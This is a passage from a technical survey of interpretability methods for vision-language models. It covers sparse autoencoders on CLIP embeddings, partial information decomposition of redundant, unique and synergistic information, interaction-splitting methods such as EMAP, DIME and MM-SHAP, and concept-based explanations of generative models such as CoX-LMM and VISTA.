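Lee and colleagues calculate where these changes happen in a simplified SAE with a single concept. In their baseball example, the image and text directions have a cosine of 0.58. If the concept always has strength 1, the best solution has two separate atoms when $\lambda$ is below about 0.57, one shared atom when it is between 0.57 and 1.26, and no atoms when it is above 1.26.

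### The cost of merging two directions

In the same simplified setting, Lee and colleagues analyse a version of the Iso-Energy loss in which the alignment term multiplies the two sets of activations without first scaling them to length 1. Their Proposition 2 states that the SAE merges a concept's two atoms once the weight exceeds

$$\lambda^{*}=\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the image direction and the text direction. For baseball the calculation goes as follows:

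1. A single merged atom misses 0.21 of the concept's mean squared activation in each modality and reproduces the other 0.79.
2. Merging therefore costs $0.21+0.21=0.42$ in reconstruction error.
3. The alignment term rewards the merged atom with $0.79\lambda$ and two separate atoms with nothing.
4. Merging pays off when $0.79\lambda>0.42$, so when $\lambda$ is above about 0.53.

The threshold depends on the angle between the two atoms. It is 0.67 for Lee and colleagues' policeman atoms, which have a cosine of 0.50, and would be 0.11 for a pair with a cosine of 0.9. A single weight can therefore merge some concepts and leave others split. The split concepts will look like image-only and text-only content, even though both modalities express them. Dhimoïla and colleagues' $\beta$ of about $10^{-4}$ is on a different scale from these thresholds, because they scale the activations first and train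 on many concepts at once.

Making the dictionary smaller also forces directions to share atoms, but Lee and colleagues prove that an SAE with too few atoms groups directions by how well one atom can represent them, regardless of meaning. The image direction for baseball might then share an atom with the image direction for softball instead of the text direction for baseball.

They also suggest why the directions differ. Contrastive training increases the average similarity of matching pairs, and a concept that is often strongly active contributes more to that average. Training would therefore do less to align the directions of rare concepts. This follows from a formula, and they present it only as a possible cause.

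### Matching two dictionaries after training

To avoid the drawback of merging, Lee and colleagues keep separate SAEs for images and text and pair their atoms by correlation. They use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning items one to one, to find the pairing with the highest total correlation. They then renumber the text atoms so that each pair shares an index, which leaves the atoms' directions unchanged.

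The highest total doesn't always include the best single match. Take two image atoms and two text atoms with invented correlations:

| Image atom | Text atom "baseball" | Text atom "bat" |
|---|---|---|
| baseball player | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| stadium | 0.62 | 0.10 |

Pairing "baseball player" with "baseball" leaves "stadium" with "bat", for a total of 0.77. The algorithm instead pairs "baseball player" with "bat" and "stadium" with "baseball", for a total of 1.22. Highly correlated atoms tend to occur together, but they don't necessarily represent the same concept.

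Every atom that ever activates gets a partner, even if it represents something only images contain. To separate an embedding into shared, image-only and text-only parts, an analyst therefore has to set a minimum correlation below which atoms count as unmatched.

Lee and colleagues compared the approaches by using the activations without rebuilding the embeddings. Each cell gives the share of COCO images for which the correct caption ranked first, then zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, both in percent. $K$ is the number of active atoms.

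| Model and SAE | One SAE | One SAE, alignment term | One SAE, group-sparse loss | Two SAEs, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, $K=16$ | 3.0 / 12.6 | 4.2 / 15.3 | 5.1 / 20.3 | 13.3 / 22.9 |
| CLIP, $K=32$ | 6.1 / 15.7 | 4.7 / 13.0 | 7.1 / 26.6 | 16.0 / 25.1 |
| CLIP, $K=64$ | 9.8 / 15.0 | 9.0 / 16.3 | 11.8 / 33.0 | 11.2 / 19.3 |
| CLIP, BatchTopK, $K=32$ | 6.3 / 16.4 | 5.8 / 13.0 | 7.8 / 28.0 | 16.2 / 22.8 |
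| CLIP large, $K=32$ | 18.2 / 38.9 | 16.8 / 39.4 | 14.2 / 45.0 | 22.6 / 35.9 |
| OpenCLIP, $K=32$ | 8.9 / 18.7 | 9.2 / 18.9 | 10.1 / 34.3 | 21.0 / 29.2 |
| OpenCLIP large, $K=32$ | 26.5 / 50.9 | 27.1 / 50.3 | 23.7 / 53.9 | 27.4 / 42.4 |

For COCO retrieval, matching did best from captions to images in every setting, and from images to captions in every setting except $K=64$, where it was 0.6 points behind. On ImageNet, the group-sparse loss did best except at $K=16$. With the two large models, the matched SAEs did worse on ImageNet than a single SAE with no alignment.

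The group-sparse loss made reconstruction worse. With CLIP at $K=32$, its mean squared error on COCO was 0.105, compared with 0.090 for the ordinary SAE and 0.089 for the matched SAEs. The alignment term had no consistent effect on reconstruction error or any other measure, so it may have been too weak in these Top-K SAEs to merge many atoms. On synthetic data, a larger weight improved alignment, but the SAE recovered the true directions less well.

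Lee and colleagues also tested the matches by editing image embeddings. For each of COCO's 80 object categories, they found the text atom most associated with captions that mention the object, then added the direction of its matched image atom to the embeddings of 100 pictures without the object. Searches with the edited embeddings found pictures containing the object more reliably than searches based on the other methods. The matches must therefore be meaningful for many common objects, although this doesn't test rare or abstract concepts.

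### Can both papers be right?

Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that one dictionary can represent what images and text share, while Lee and colleagues conclude that using one dictionary for both reduces accuracy. Their retrieval results don't resolve this disagreement because they measure different things. Suppose a photograph of a zebra activates only an image atom, its caption activates only a text atom, and the two atoms' directions have a cosine of 0.9. The rebuilt embeddings then have a similarity of 0.9, but the activations have a similarity of 0.

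A completely split dictionary can thus retrieve well from rebuilt embeddings, as Dhimoïla and colleagues did, but must fail when retrieval uses activations, as in Lee and colleagues' tests. For example, before matching, Lee and colleagues' two SAEs already had the lowest reconstruction error but found the right caption for 0.0% of images. The removal experiment by Dhimoïla and colleagues shows that the part rebuilt from shared atoms is enough for most matching, but an image and its caption may still activate different atoms. Lee and colleagues' tables show how well the atoms correspond, without testing whether a common dictionary loses information needed for retrieval.

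The two accounts are also closer geometrically than they seem. Let $m$ be the direction halfway between baseball's image direction $\phi$ and text direction $\psi$, and let $d$ be a direction at right angles to it. With a cosine of 0.58,

$$\phi=0.89\,m+0.46\,d,\qquad \psi=0.89\,m-0.46\,d$$

So one shared atom for $m$, an image-only atom for $d$ and a text-only atom for $-d$ together reconstruct both directions exactly. For their synthetic data, Dhimoïla and colleagues likewise constructed two dictionaries that produce identical embeddings, one with shared atoms and small corrections and the other with separate atoms.

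Lee and colleagues' proof that merging loses accuracy assumes that each concept activates only one atom, which excludes such corrections. A common dictionary is therefore still possible even if their evidence that the directions differ is correct. It is more economical if different concepts need similar corrections, because a few single-modality atoms can then serve baseball, policemen and zebras alike. Separate dictionaries need fewer atoms if every concept has its own $d$. Comparing $\phi-\psi$ across many of Lee and colleagues' matched pairs would test whether concepts share corrections. The small loss of variance in Dhimoïla and colleagues' SAEs is compatible with common corrections, but it could also mean that a weight of $10^{-4}$ merges few concepts that are far apart.

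### Training the encoder to be sparse

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) make the embedding itself sparse, so they don't need a separate dictionary. They train a CLIP model from the start with a ReLU after the last layer and a much longer embedding. The task is still to match images with captions.

Because the ReLU leaves no negative numbers, two embeddings have a similarity above zero only if at least one feature is active in both. Matching pairs must therefore share features, while the similarity of mismatched pairs is lowest when they share none. A feature that activated only for images would add nothing to the similarity with any caption, and because the model scales embeddings to length 1, it would also reduce the values of the features that do. Training therefore favours shared features. Qin and colleagues describe the resulting features as multimodal, in contrast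 to the mostly single-modality atoms of SAEs trained afterwards. For the same reason, the model probably discards much image-only information instead of keeping it in separate features.

In small experiments with 15 million pairs, ReLU alone reduced accuracy, and a longer embedding helped only together with ReLU. Forcing sparsity with a Top-K rule or a penalty on total activation worked less well, perhaps because it restricts the model from the start of training, whereas ReLU lets sparsity develop gradually. A lower cap on $1/\tau$, the factor by which CLIP multiplies similarities, also left fewer features active. Qin and colleagues have no complete explanation for this effect.

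They then trained large models on 2.2 billion pairs, with 55,296 features per embedding and caps of 50 and 40:

| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse, cap 50 | Sparse, cap 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average of six general image tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| COCO, correct caption first | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |
| COCO, correct image first | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |

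Making the embeddings sparser barely hurt classification but made retrieval worse. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions often mention several subjects. If so, a concept explanation based on these features might omit parts of the scene, such as the grass behind a zebra.

The similarity between images that activate the same feature was measured with CLIP's image encoder. On ImageNet, the average similarity was 0.549 and 0.559 for the two sparse models, about 0.52 for two existing SAEs, and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. The sparse models' features are thus somewhat more consistent than the SAEs' atoms. The measure covers only images, so it can't confirm that a feature means the same thing in text.

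### How to choose a route

Sparse CLIP requires training a new model or using one already trained with this method. Its features explain that model's embeddings, not those of an existing CLIP or SigLIP model. It suits applications that need shared concepts and can do without image-only detail.

For an existing model, a single dictionary with an alignment term is the most direct way to get the three sums, and it allows edits such as the one from ruby to sapphire. An ordinary Top-K or BatchTopK SAE is also worth training, since these sometimes performed equally well without the term. If the explanation will use the activations themselves to classify images, the group-sparse loss has given better results and is a good choice if its higher reconstruction error is acceptable. If the only aim is to bring image and text embeddings closer together for retrieval, centring is simpler than removing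 atoms and lost less accuracy.

Two matched dictionaries are better for studying how each modality represents a concept, or when accurate reconstruction matters most. Atoms without a well-correlated partner should go in a provisional group, because the other SAE may have split the same concept across several atoms.

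## Separating shared, unique and combined information between modalities

Sorting an embedding into shared, image-only and text-only parts describes what each input contains, but some answers depend on both inputs together. Suppose a photograph shows a zebra and a horse side by side, and someone is equally likely to ask which animal is on the left or which is on the right. Neither the photograph nor the question is enough to determine the answer alone. Researchers use the term "synergy" for information that is available only from the two inputs combined.

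### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition (PID) divides up what two inputs reveal about a target. Let $X_1$ be the image, $X_2$ the text and $Y$ the target, such as the answer to a question. PID defines four quantities, none of them negative: redundancy $R$, which either input provides by itself; unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$, which only one of them provides; and synergy $S$. As *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) sets out, they satisfy

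$$I(X_1;Y)=R+U_1,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=R+U_2,\qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

where $I$ is mutual information, measured in bits. Three small cases show how this works. In the first, both inputs are copies of the same random bit, which is also the target. In the second, the inputs are two independent random bits and the target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. In the third, the target is 1 only if both independent bits are 1.

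| Target | $X_1$ alone | $X_2$ alone | Both | $R$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| And | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The answer to the question about the zebra and the horse is the exclusive-or of two bits. One encodes which animal stands on the left, and the other encodes which side the question is about. Neither bit alone predicts the answer.

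For the first two rows, the equations leave only one solution. For the third they don't, because three equations can't fix four unknowns. No redundancy, 0.31 bits unique to each input and 0.19 bits of synergy would fit equally well. PID therefore needs a further definition, and several exist. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, a different team from the one that described the modality gap, adopt this one:

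$$S=I_p-\min_{q\in\Delta_p}I_q$$

Here $I_p$ is the information that both inputs together provide about the target under the true distribution $p$, and $I_q$ is the same quantity under another distribution $q$. The set $\Delta_p$ contains every $q$ in which each input has the same relation to the target as in $p$, though the two inputs may be paired differently. In the "and" case, both bits relate to the target in the same way, so one allowed $q$ makes them identical. The second bit then adds no information, so the total drops from 0.81 to 0.31 bits, and the synergy is the difference, 0.50 bits.

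That case also shows that redundancy differs from shared content. The two bits are independent, yet their redundancy is 0.31 bits, because each sometimes rules out the same answer. Conversely, shared content can produce synergy. One example is CLIP's task of deciding whether a caption belongs to an image, when half of the pairs are mismatched. Neither input alone is enough to tell whether the pair matches, so all the information is synergistic, although the model decides by comparing concepts that both inputs contain. An analyst can't infer redundancy or synergy from a list of shared atoms without specifying the target.

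### Estimating the four quantities

A computer can find the best $q$ exactly when the data take only a few discrete values. This is harder for embeddings, which consist of hundreds of continuous numbers and practically never repeat, so counting how often each combination occurs is impossible. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) notes that definitions made for discrete data are difficult to extend to continuous data.

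Liang and colleagues offer two estimators. The first, CVX, sorts each input into clusters or bins and solves a convex problem over the resulting table, which is practical for up to about 100 values per variable. The second, BATCH, keeps the continuous vectors but needs a target with a limited number of values:

1. Train one classifier to predict the target from images alone and another to predict it from text alone.
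2. For a batch of examples, have two small networks assign a weight to every combination of an image, a text and a target value.
3. Rescale the weights repeatedly until they agree with the two classifiers, so that they represent a distribution in $\Delta_p$.
4. Adjust the networks to approach the $q$ that the definition asks for, and compute the four quantities from it.

Both estimators reproduced the "and" and exclusive-or values exactly, but they were much less accurate on artificial high-dimensional data. For a dataset with 0.58 bits of redundancy and nothing else, CVX estimated 0.16 bits and BATCH 0.29. For one with only synergy, 0.56 bits of it, BATCH estimated 0.15 bits of synergy and 0.11 bits of redundancy. (The true totals are also estimates, based on the accuracy of the best model.) Liang and colleagues emphasise that the estimators usually rank the quantities correctly, but on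 one mixed dataset without any synergy, CVX's highest estimate was for synergy, so small differences between estimates mean little.

The large differences on real data are plausible. VQA 2.0 is a dataset of questions about photographs, which its makers balanced so that the text of a question alone would not be enough to answer it. Synergy made up 75% of the estimated information in this dataset, and people who rated 50 examples also judged synergy to be the main kind of information.

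PID describes the task if the target is the correct answer, and the model if the target is the model's answer. Either way, the quantities are averages over a dataset, so they don't explain individual predictions.

### Splitting one prediction

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, split a model's output into a part that text and image contribute separately and a part that depends on their combination. They call the method EMAP, for empirical multimodally-additive function projection. It runs the model on every pairing of the $N$ texts and $N$ images in a test set, including pairs that never occurred together. The additive part of the output $f$ for text $t_i$ and image $v_i$ is then

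$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac1N\sum_{j}f(t_i,v_j)+\frac1N\sum_{j}f(t_j,v_i)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k}f(t_j,v_k)$$

which is the text's average over all images, plus the image's average over all texts, minus the overall average. Of all functions that add a text score to an image score, this one comes closest to the model in squared error.

Take a model's score for the answer "zebra", with two questions and two photographs:

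| Question | Photograph | Output | Additive part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which animal is this? | zebra | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Which animal is this? | horse | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| What colour is the grass? | zebra | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| What colour is the grass? | horse | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The score averages 2.5 for the animal question over the two photographs, 2.5 for the zebra photograph over the two questions, and 1.5 overall. The additive part for the first row is 2.5 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 3.5, which leaves 0.5 for the interaction. Most of the score of 4 comes from adding two separate preferences for "zebra", one due to the question and one due to the photograph. If the outputs were 4, 0, 0 and 4, as in an exclusive-or, the additive part would be 2 in every row, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

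In a dual encoder the output is the dot product of an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $y$, and the interaction part works out to

$$(x-\bar x)\cdot(y-\bar y)$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over the test set. Centring the embeddings, as SpLiCE does before it looks for words, thus removes the additive part.

Hessel and Lee tested whether a model benefits from interactions by replacing its outputs with their additive parts and measuring accuracy again. They applied this to LXMERT, a 2019 model that processes image regions and words jointly. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, another balanced set of questions about images. The model evidently combined question and image on both datasets.

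Seven tasks based on social media posts gave a different result. On six of them, accuracy hardly changed. For one set of tweets with sentiment labels, a linear model reached 76.1% and the best model capable of interactions reached 80.9%. The additive part of the better model scored 80.7% on its own, so the gain must have come almost entirely from better use of the text and image separately rather than from combining them.

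Synergy can still be present when the loss under EMAP is small. The "and" of two bits has 0.5 bits of synergy, yet adding the bits and checking whether the sum exceeds 1.5 always gives the right answer. Hessel and Lee point out that additive models can represent 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. EMAP detects whether a model's decisions need more than a sum, which is a stricter condition than synergy in PID. The result also depends on the test set, since other photographs would change the averages.

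### Explaining the two parts separately

*DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same split to explain individual predictions. It applies LIME, an older explanation method, to the additive part and the interaction part separately. LIME hides random pieces of an input, such as image regions or words, records how the output changes, and fits a linear model that gives each piece a weight. DIME does this for each of the two inputs in both parts, which gives four explanations.

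In their main example, LXMERT is asked what a table is made of and answers "glass". Ordinary LIME highlights parts of the table and a glass bottle, which leaves open whether the model confused the two objects. The explanation of the additive part highlights the bottle, a wine glass and the table, which all make "glass" a likely answer for this picture regardless of the question. The explanation of the interaction highlights only the table. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the model identified the table as the reason for its answer. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the bottle still raised the score through the additive part, and the model might have given the same answer without the interaction. Comparing the sizes of the two parts for "glass" and for its closest competitor, say "wood", would settle this.

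The split requires $N^2$ runs of the model, and LIME multiplies that by the number of perturbed inputs. DIME saves time by storing the outputs for all pairs of a fixed set of examples and reusing them. Its explanations are heatmaps and word weights, so they have the usual limits of heatmaps. The split doesn't depend on LIME, so an analyst could instead remove a concept from the image and see which of the two parts changes.

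### How much each modality contributes

*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) measures what share of a prediction comes from each modality. Deleting the image and measuring how far accuracy falls fails to do this when a model has to judge whether an image and a caption match. A model that correctly rejects a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat will probably also reject the caption with no picture, so accuracy stays the same and the image appears not to matter.

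MM-SHAP therefore uses the model's output, whether or not it is correct. It treats image patches and text tokens as players in a game and computes each one's Shapley value, the average change in the output when that token is added to a set $A$ of other tokens:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{A\not\ni j}\frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\bigl[f(A\cup\{j\})-f(A)\bigr]$$

The sum covers all sets without token $j$, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Since the number of sets doubles with each added token, MM-SHAP samples some of them at random. The textual share is the sum of $|\phi_j|$ over text tokens divided by the sum over all tokens. Because these are absolute values, a word that lowers the output counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

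In 2022, Parcalabescu and Frank found that CLIP relied on images and text about equally, while LXMERT relied more on images and ALBEF, another early vision-language model, relied more on text. This contradicted a common belief that models always neglect the same modality. Earlier studies, which measured accuracy, had disagreed about which modality that was.

Equal shares for text and image don't show that a model combines them. Suppose the output is 0 with both inputs hidden, 1 with either one visible and 4 with both visible. Text adds 1 if it is revealed first and 3 if it is revealed second, an average of 2. The same is true of the image, so each gets a 50% share. If the output were instead 2 with either one visible, the 4 with both would just be the sum of their separate effects, but each share would still be 50%.

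### Measurements on recent generative models

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied PID to 26 open generative vision-language models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. They took each model's own answer as the target. To find out what a model would answer from one input alone, they replaced the other input's embeddings with random noise of the same average and spread. They then applied BATCH.

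Synergy and text-unique information were the largest components. Models with more synergy tended to be more accurate on MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. The correlations were weaker on questions about relations between objects (0.36) and on medical questions (0.43), where text-unique information was higher. Synergy also differed between model families. On MMBench, it was 1.11 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 for Gemma3-4B. When Xiu and colleagues repeated the training of LLaVA-1.5, synergy stayed low while the module connecting the image encoder to the language model was trained to align the two, then rose once the model was trained on instructions about images.

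Xiu and colleagues tested their synergy estimate by removing the image. Accuracy fell most in models with high synergy, with a correlation of 0.81 on MMBench. This support is weaker than it seems, because the estimate already depends on how the answer changes when noise replaces the image.

The values can't be read as bits. In one example with four options, those for Gemma3-4B add up to 2.44, although a choice among four options carries at most 2 bits. Another example asks which state a map shows. Gemma guessed Vermont from the text alone and correctly chose Massachusetts with the map, but the estimated synergy was zero. Xiu and colleagues interpret this as the image correcting a guess without any fusion. But choosing the correct letter requires both the map, to identify the state, and the text, to match that state to a letter, so it is more likely that the estimator missed the synergy. The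 letter format may also partly explain why image-unique information was small throughout.

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, seem to find the opposite. They applied a different estimator to every layer of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 on six kinds of GQA question. At the last layer of LLaVA-1.5, about 82% of the information was unique to language. The abstract reports synergy below 2%, but the averages in the results come to about 6%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models translate visual evidence into language more than they fuse the two.

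The disagreement comes largely from what each paper counts as language. Xiu and colleagues use the text as it enters the model, while Wu and colleagues use the vectors at the question's positions in each layer, which take in image content through attention. Suppose a middle layer combines the photograph and the question to identify the animal on the left as a zebra, and adds this information to the question's vectors. From then on, those vectors can predict the answer on their own, so PID counts the information as unique to language, even though computing it required both inputs. A model can therefore show low synergy in late layers even if it combined image and text earlier.

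Wu and colleagues tested the translation account by blocking attention from image to question positions in LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that image-unique information, synergy and the total would all rise, and all three did in two of the six tasks. The size of the totals is another reason for caution. In LLaVA-1.5 they range from 14 to 32 bits, but GQA has about 1,800 possible answers, so an answer can carry no more than 11 bits.

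### Training encoders to keep the parts apart

In *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence*, Liang (2024) argues that measuring the interactions a task requires helps researchers to design methods that learn them. Ordinary contrastive training favours what images and text share. FactorCL (factorised contrastive learning, 2023) trains separate representations for shared and unique information about a target, based on two quantities:

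$$\text{shared}=I(X_1;X_2)-I(X_1;X_2\mid Y)$$

$$\text{unique to the image}=I(X_1;Y)-I(X_1;X_2)+I(X_1;X_2\mid Y)$$

The second quantity is what the image adds once the text is known. Since none of the terms can be computed exactly, FactorCL raises lower bounds on those with a plus sign and reduces upper bounds on those with a minus sign. When there are no labels, it uses altered copies of the inputs in place of $Y$, on the assumption that the alterations preserve everything relevant to the task. Mirroring a photograph would violate this assumption for the question about the zebra and the horse, because it swaps left and right.

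In PID terms, the first quantity equals $R-S$ and the second equals $U_1+S$. For an exclusive-or they are −1 and 1, so the second quantity counts the synergy as unique to the image, and the same calculation for the text counts it as unique to the text. Two separate encoders can store the information needed for an answer that depends on both modalities, but a later component has to combine it.

DisentangledSSL (2024), which researchers have also tried on biological data, works in two steps and needs no target. It first learns a shared representation $Z_c$ of the image by maximising

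$$I(Z_c;X_2)-\beta\,I(Z_c;X_1\mid X_2)$$

which rewards information about the text and penalises anything else from the image. It then learns an image-specific representation $Z_s$ that preserves the rest of the image while having as little information as possible in common with $Z_c$. Ideally $Z_c$ contains exactly the information that image and text share, $Z_s$ is independent of it, and the two together lose nothing.

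That ideal can be impossible to achieve. Suppose photographs show a zebra or a horse equally often, and one caption in ten names the wrong animal. Image and caption then share 0.53 bits. To keep all 0.53 bits, $Z_c$ has to encode which animal the photograph shows, which takes a full bit. Any less detailed representation predicts the caption less well, so adjusting the weight $\beta$ can only trade detail against prediction accuracy.

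Even when a perfect separation exists, it may not be unique. Let one bit $C$ indicate whether the photograph shows a zebra or a horse, and an independent bit $B$ whether the background is blurred. If $Z_c=C$, then $Z_s=B$ is a perfect separation. But so is the exclusive-or of $B$ and $C$, which is also independent of $C$ and recovers everything when combined with it. Both solutions score the same under the objective, but in the second, $Z_s$ has no fixed meaning, because the same value indicates a blurred background for a zebra and a sharp one for a horse.

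Choosing between them requires further assumptions or data, such as labels for blur or pairs of photographs that differ only in their background. A classifier trained on $Z_s$ alone would tell them apart in this example, because it would identify blur perfectly in the first solution and no better than chance in the second. Low overlap between the two representations therefore does not establish that either one corresponds to a concept a person would name.

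## Explaining models that generate text about images

A generative vision-language model represents an image as many vectors rather than a single embedding. LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 tokens and runs them through a language model with 32 layers. That makes 18,432 vectors for one image, plus those for the question and answer, so an explanation has to specify which positions and layers it describes.

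Which parts of the image matter also depends on the question. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so if the image comes before the question, the vectors for a zebra's patches are the same whether the user asks about the zebra or the grass. The difference arises at later positions, where attention copies in image content. The answer's tokens come closer to showing what the model used for its answer than the image tokens, which show what was available to it.

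As in CLIP's image encoder, each layer adds to a token's vector. After the last layer, the output matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model chooses the next token from these scores. The logit lens applies $W_U$ to a vector from an earlier layer, or to an atom, to find the highest-scoring tokens.

### CoX-LMM: the concepts behind one word

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, simplify the problem by studying one word at a time. Their method, CoX-LMM, works as follows for "dog":

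1. Run a captioning model on the COCO photographs and keep those for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain "dog".
2. For each photograph, record the vector from which the model predicts the word "dog". This gave 3,693 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, which form the columns of a matrix $Z$.
3. Factor $Z$ into a dictionary $U$ of 20 concepts and a matrix $V$ that contains each photograph's weights.
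4. Describe each concept $u_k$ twice, by the five photographs with the highest weights and by the top words in $W_Uu_k$. A filter removes very short words, function words and anything that isn't English.

The third step uses semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (Semi-NMF):

$$\min_{U,V}\ \|Z-UV\|_F^2+\lambda\|V\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad V\ge 0,\ \|u_k\|_2\le 1$$

As in SpLiCE, the second term keeps most weights at zero. Only the weights have to be non-negative. Ordinary non-negative factorisation would require the same of $Z$ and $U$, but a language model's vectors contain negative numbers. Suppose the direction for "long hair" is (1, 0) and the direction for "black" is (−0.6, 0.8). A photograph with the vector (0.4, 0.8) then has a weight of 1 for each concept. To explain a new photograph, CoX-LMM keeps $U$ fixed and solves only for the weights.

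Parekh and colleagues ran their main experiments on DePALM, which connects a CLIP image encoder to the language model OPT-6.7B and compresses each image into ten tokens. Training on captioned COCO photographs changed only the connector. They took the vectors from the language model's last layer. The 20 concepts for "dog" included hot dogs, black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, running or playing, herds, and dogs with cats. Several concepts can be active at once, as they were for a small, long-haired dog in black and white.

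The dictionary was evaluated by finding the most active concept for each test photograph and using CLIP to score how well the concept's words matched the photograph. Overlap is the average share of words that one concept has in common with another.

| Source of the words | Match, "dog" | Match, 30 other nouns | Overlap, 30 other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.519 | 0.516 | |
| Dictionary learned from noise images | 0.425 | 0.521 | |
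| Stored example vectors | 0.546 | 0.626 | 0.443 |
| PCA (directions at right angles) | 0.559 | 0.547 | 0.050 |
| K-means (one cluster per image) | 0.599 | 0.637 | 0.452 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.610 | 0.631 | 0.156 |
| Human captions | 0.783 | 0.763 | |

On the 30 nouns, Semi-NMF scores a little under halfway between random words and human captions. But storing some of the vectors and decoding the nearest one does almost as well, presumably because any vector taken when the model is about to produce "dog" decodes into words about dogs. The stronger argument for Semi-NMF is its low overlap, which means the concepts describe different things. Comparing each concept's words with those of another concept in the same dictionary would be a better test than comparing them with random words.

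Some concepts were also more precise than others. Parekh and colleagues labelled 160 test photographs by hand and checked which ones strongly activated each of four concepts. The hot dog concept was right every time, the black dog concept 93% of the time, and the brown dog concept 76% of the time. The bulldog concept, which also activated for toy dogs, was right 50% of the time.

The image encoder and the score both came from CLIP, so the score could have been biased towards CLIP's features. Replacing the encoder with one trained only to fill in missing parts of images, without any text, left the score for "dog" almost unchanged at 0.602. The method also worked on LLaVA-1.5, with a score of 0.595.

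CoX-LMM describes the model's internal vector when it generates "dog", but doesn't explain why the model generated that word. All the photographs in the dictionary led to "dog", so they can't show what would have led to "wolf". Parekh and colleagues leave measuring each concept's importance to other methods. The description is also incomplete, because they used 20 concepts, roughly the smallest number that halved the reconstruction error.

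### Labelling atoms with a second model

CoX-LMM needs a separate dictionary for each word, whereas an SAE trained on all the tokens in a layer can cover any subject. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE inside LLaVA-NeXT-8B and used a larger model, LLaVA-OV-72B, to label its atoms. The larger model receives the five images that activate an atom most on average, with all inactive patches blacked out, and describes what the visible regions have in common. Zhang and colleagues also report that setting atoms to high values steers what LLaVA-NeXT writes.

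Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) extend this to text in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*. They use the same SAE at layer 24 and examine the first 5,000 of its 131,072 atoms. The labelling model writes one description of each atom from its top images and another from its top texts, in which brackets mark the active tokens. It also receives each image's question and answer, because the black masks remove so much context. The paper counts an atom as multimodal if its two descriptions have a cosine similarity above 0.8 according to both CLIP and ALIGN.

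Of the 5,000 atoms, 2,291 were textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal, while the other 2,107 received no usable label. The multimodal atoms include one for kayaking and one for breakfast food. The number of multimodal atoms depends heavily on the cutoff, falling from 223 at 0.7 to 23 at 0.9.

Lanza and colleagues report much better visual labels than the original method of Zhang and colleagues. When CLIP ranked all descriptions by how well they fitted an atom's images, the right one came first 45% of the time, compared with 15% for the original method. But the newer method visually labelled fewer atoms than the original's 1,391, so if each method was ranked only against its own descriptions, the right one had fewer competitors. The newer method may also have skipped the hardest atoms. In a second test, which matched images to broad categories such as "object" and "texture", the two methods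 scored nearly the same.

Lanza and colleagues tested steering on one example. They asked LLaVA-NeXT for a story about a person and set one atom of each kind to 60, about 20 times the average activation. The multimodal atom seemed to change the story most, and the changes were larger when the prompt included an image. One atom per kind is too few to establish a difference between the kinds, and Lanza and colleagues do not claim a causal relationship.

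### VISTA: reading image tokens with a text dictionary

Some language models already have SAEs trained on text, with a published description for each atom. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, reuse them for images. Their method, VISTA, retrains the projector, the linear layer that converts the image encoder's output into tokens, with the loss

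$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\bigl\|\mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l)-e^l\bigr\|_2^2$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the answer's words. The second requires that the text SAE can rebuild the image tokens $e^l$ in each layer of the set $M$, chosen to be the first five layers. The image encoder and the language model stay fixed.

Another model tested the labels by judging, for each layer, whether at least one of the descriptions of the three atoms that the image tokens activated most matched something visible in the image. With the language model Gemma-2-2B and the image encoder DINOv2, VISTA tripled the average rate of such matches compared with an ordinary projector. The test is lenient because one good description in three is enough, but it applies the same standard to both projectors.

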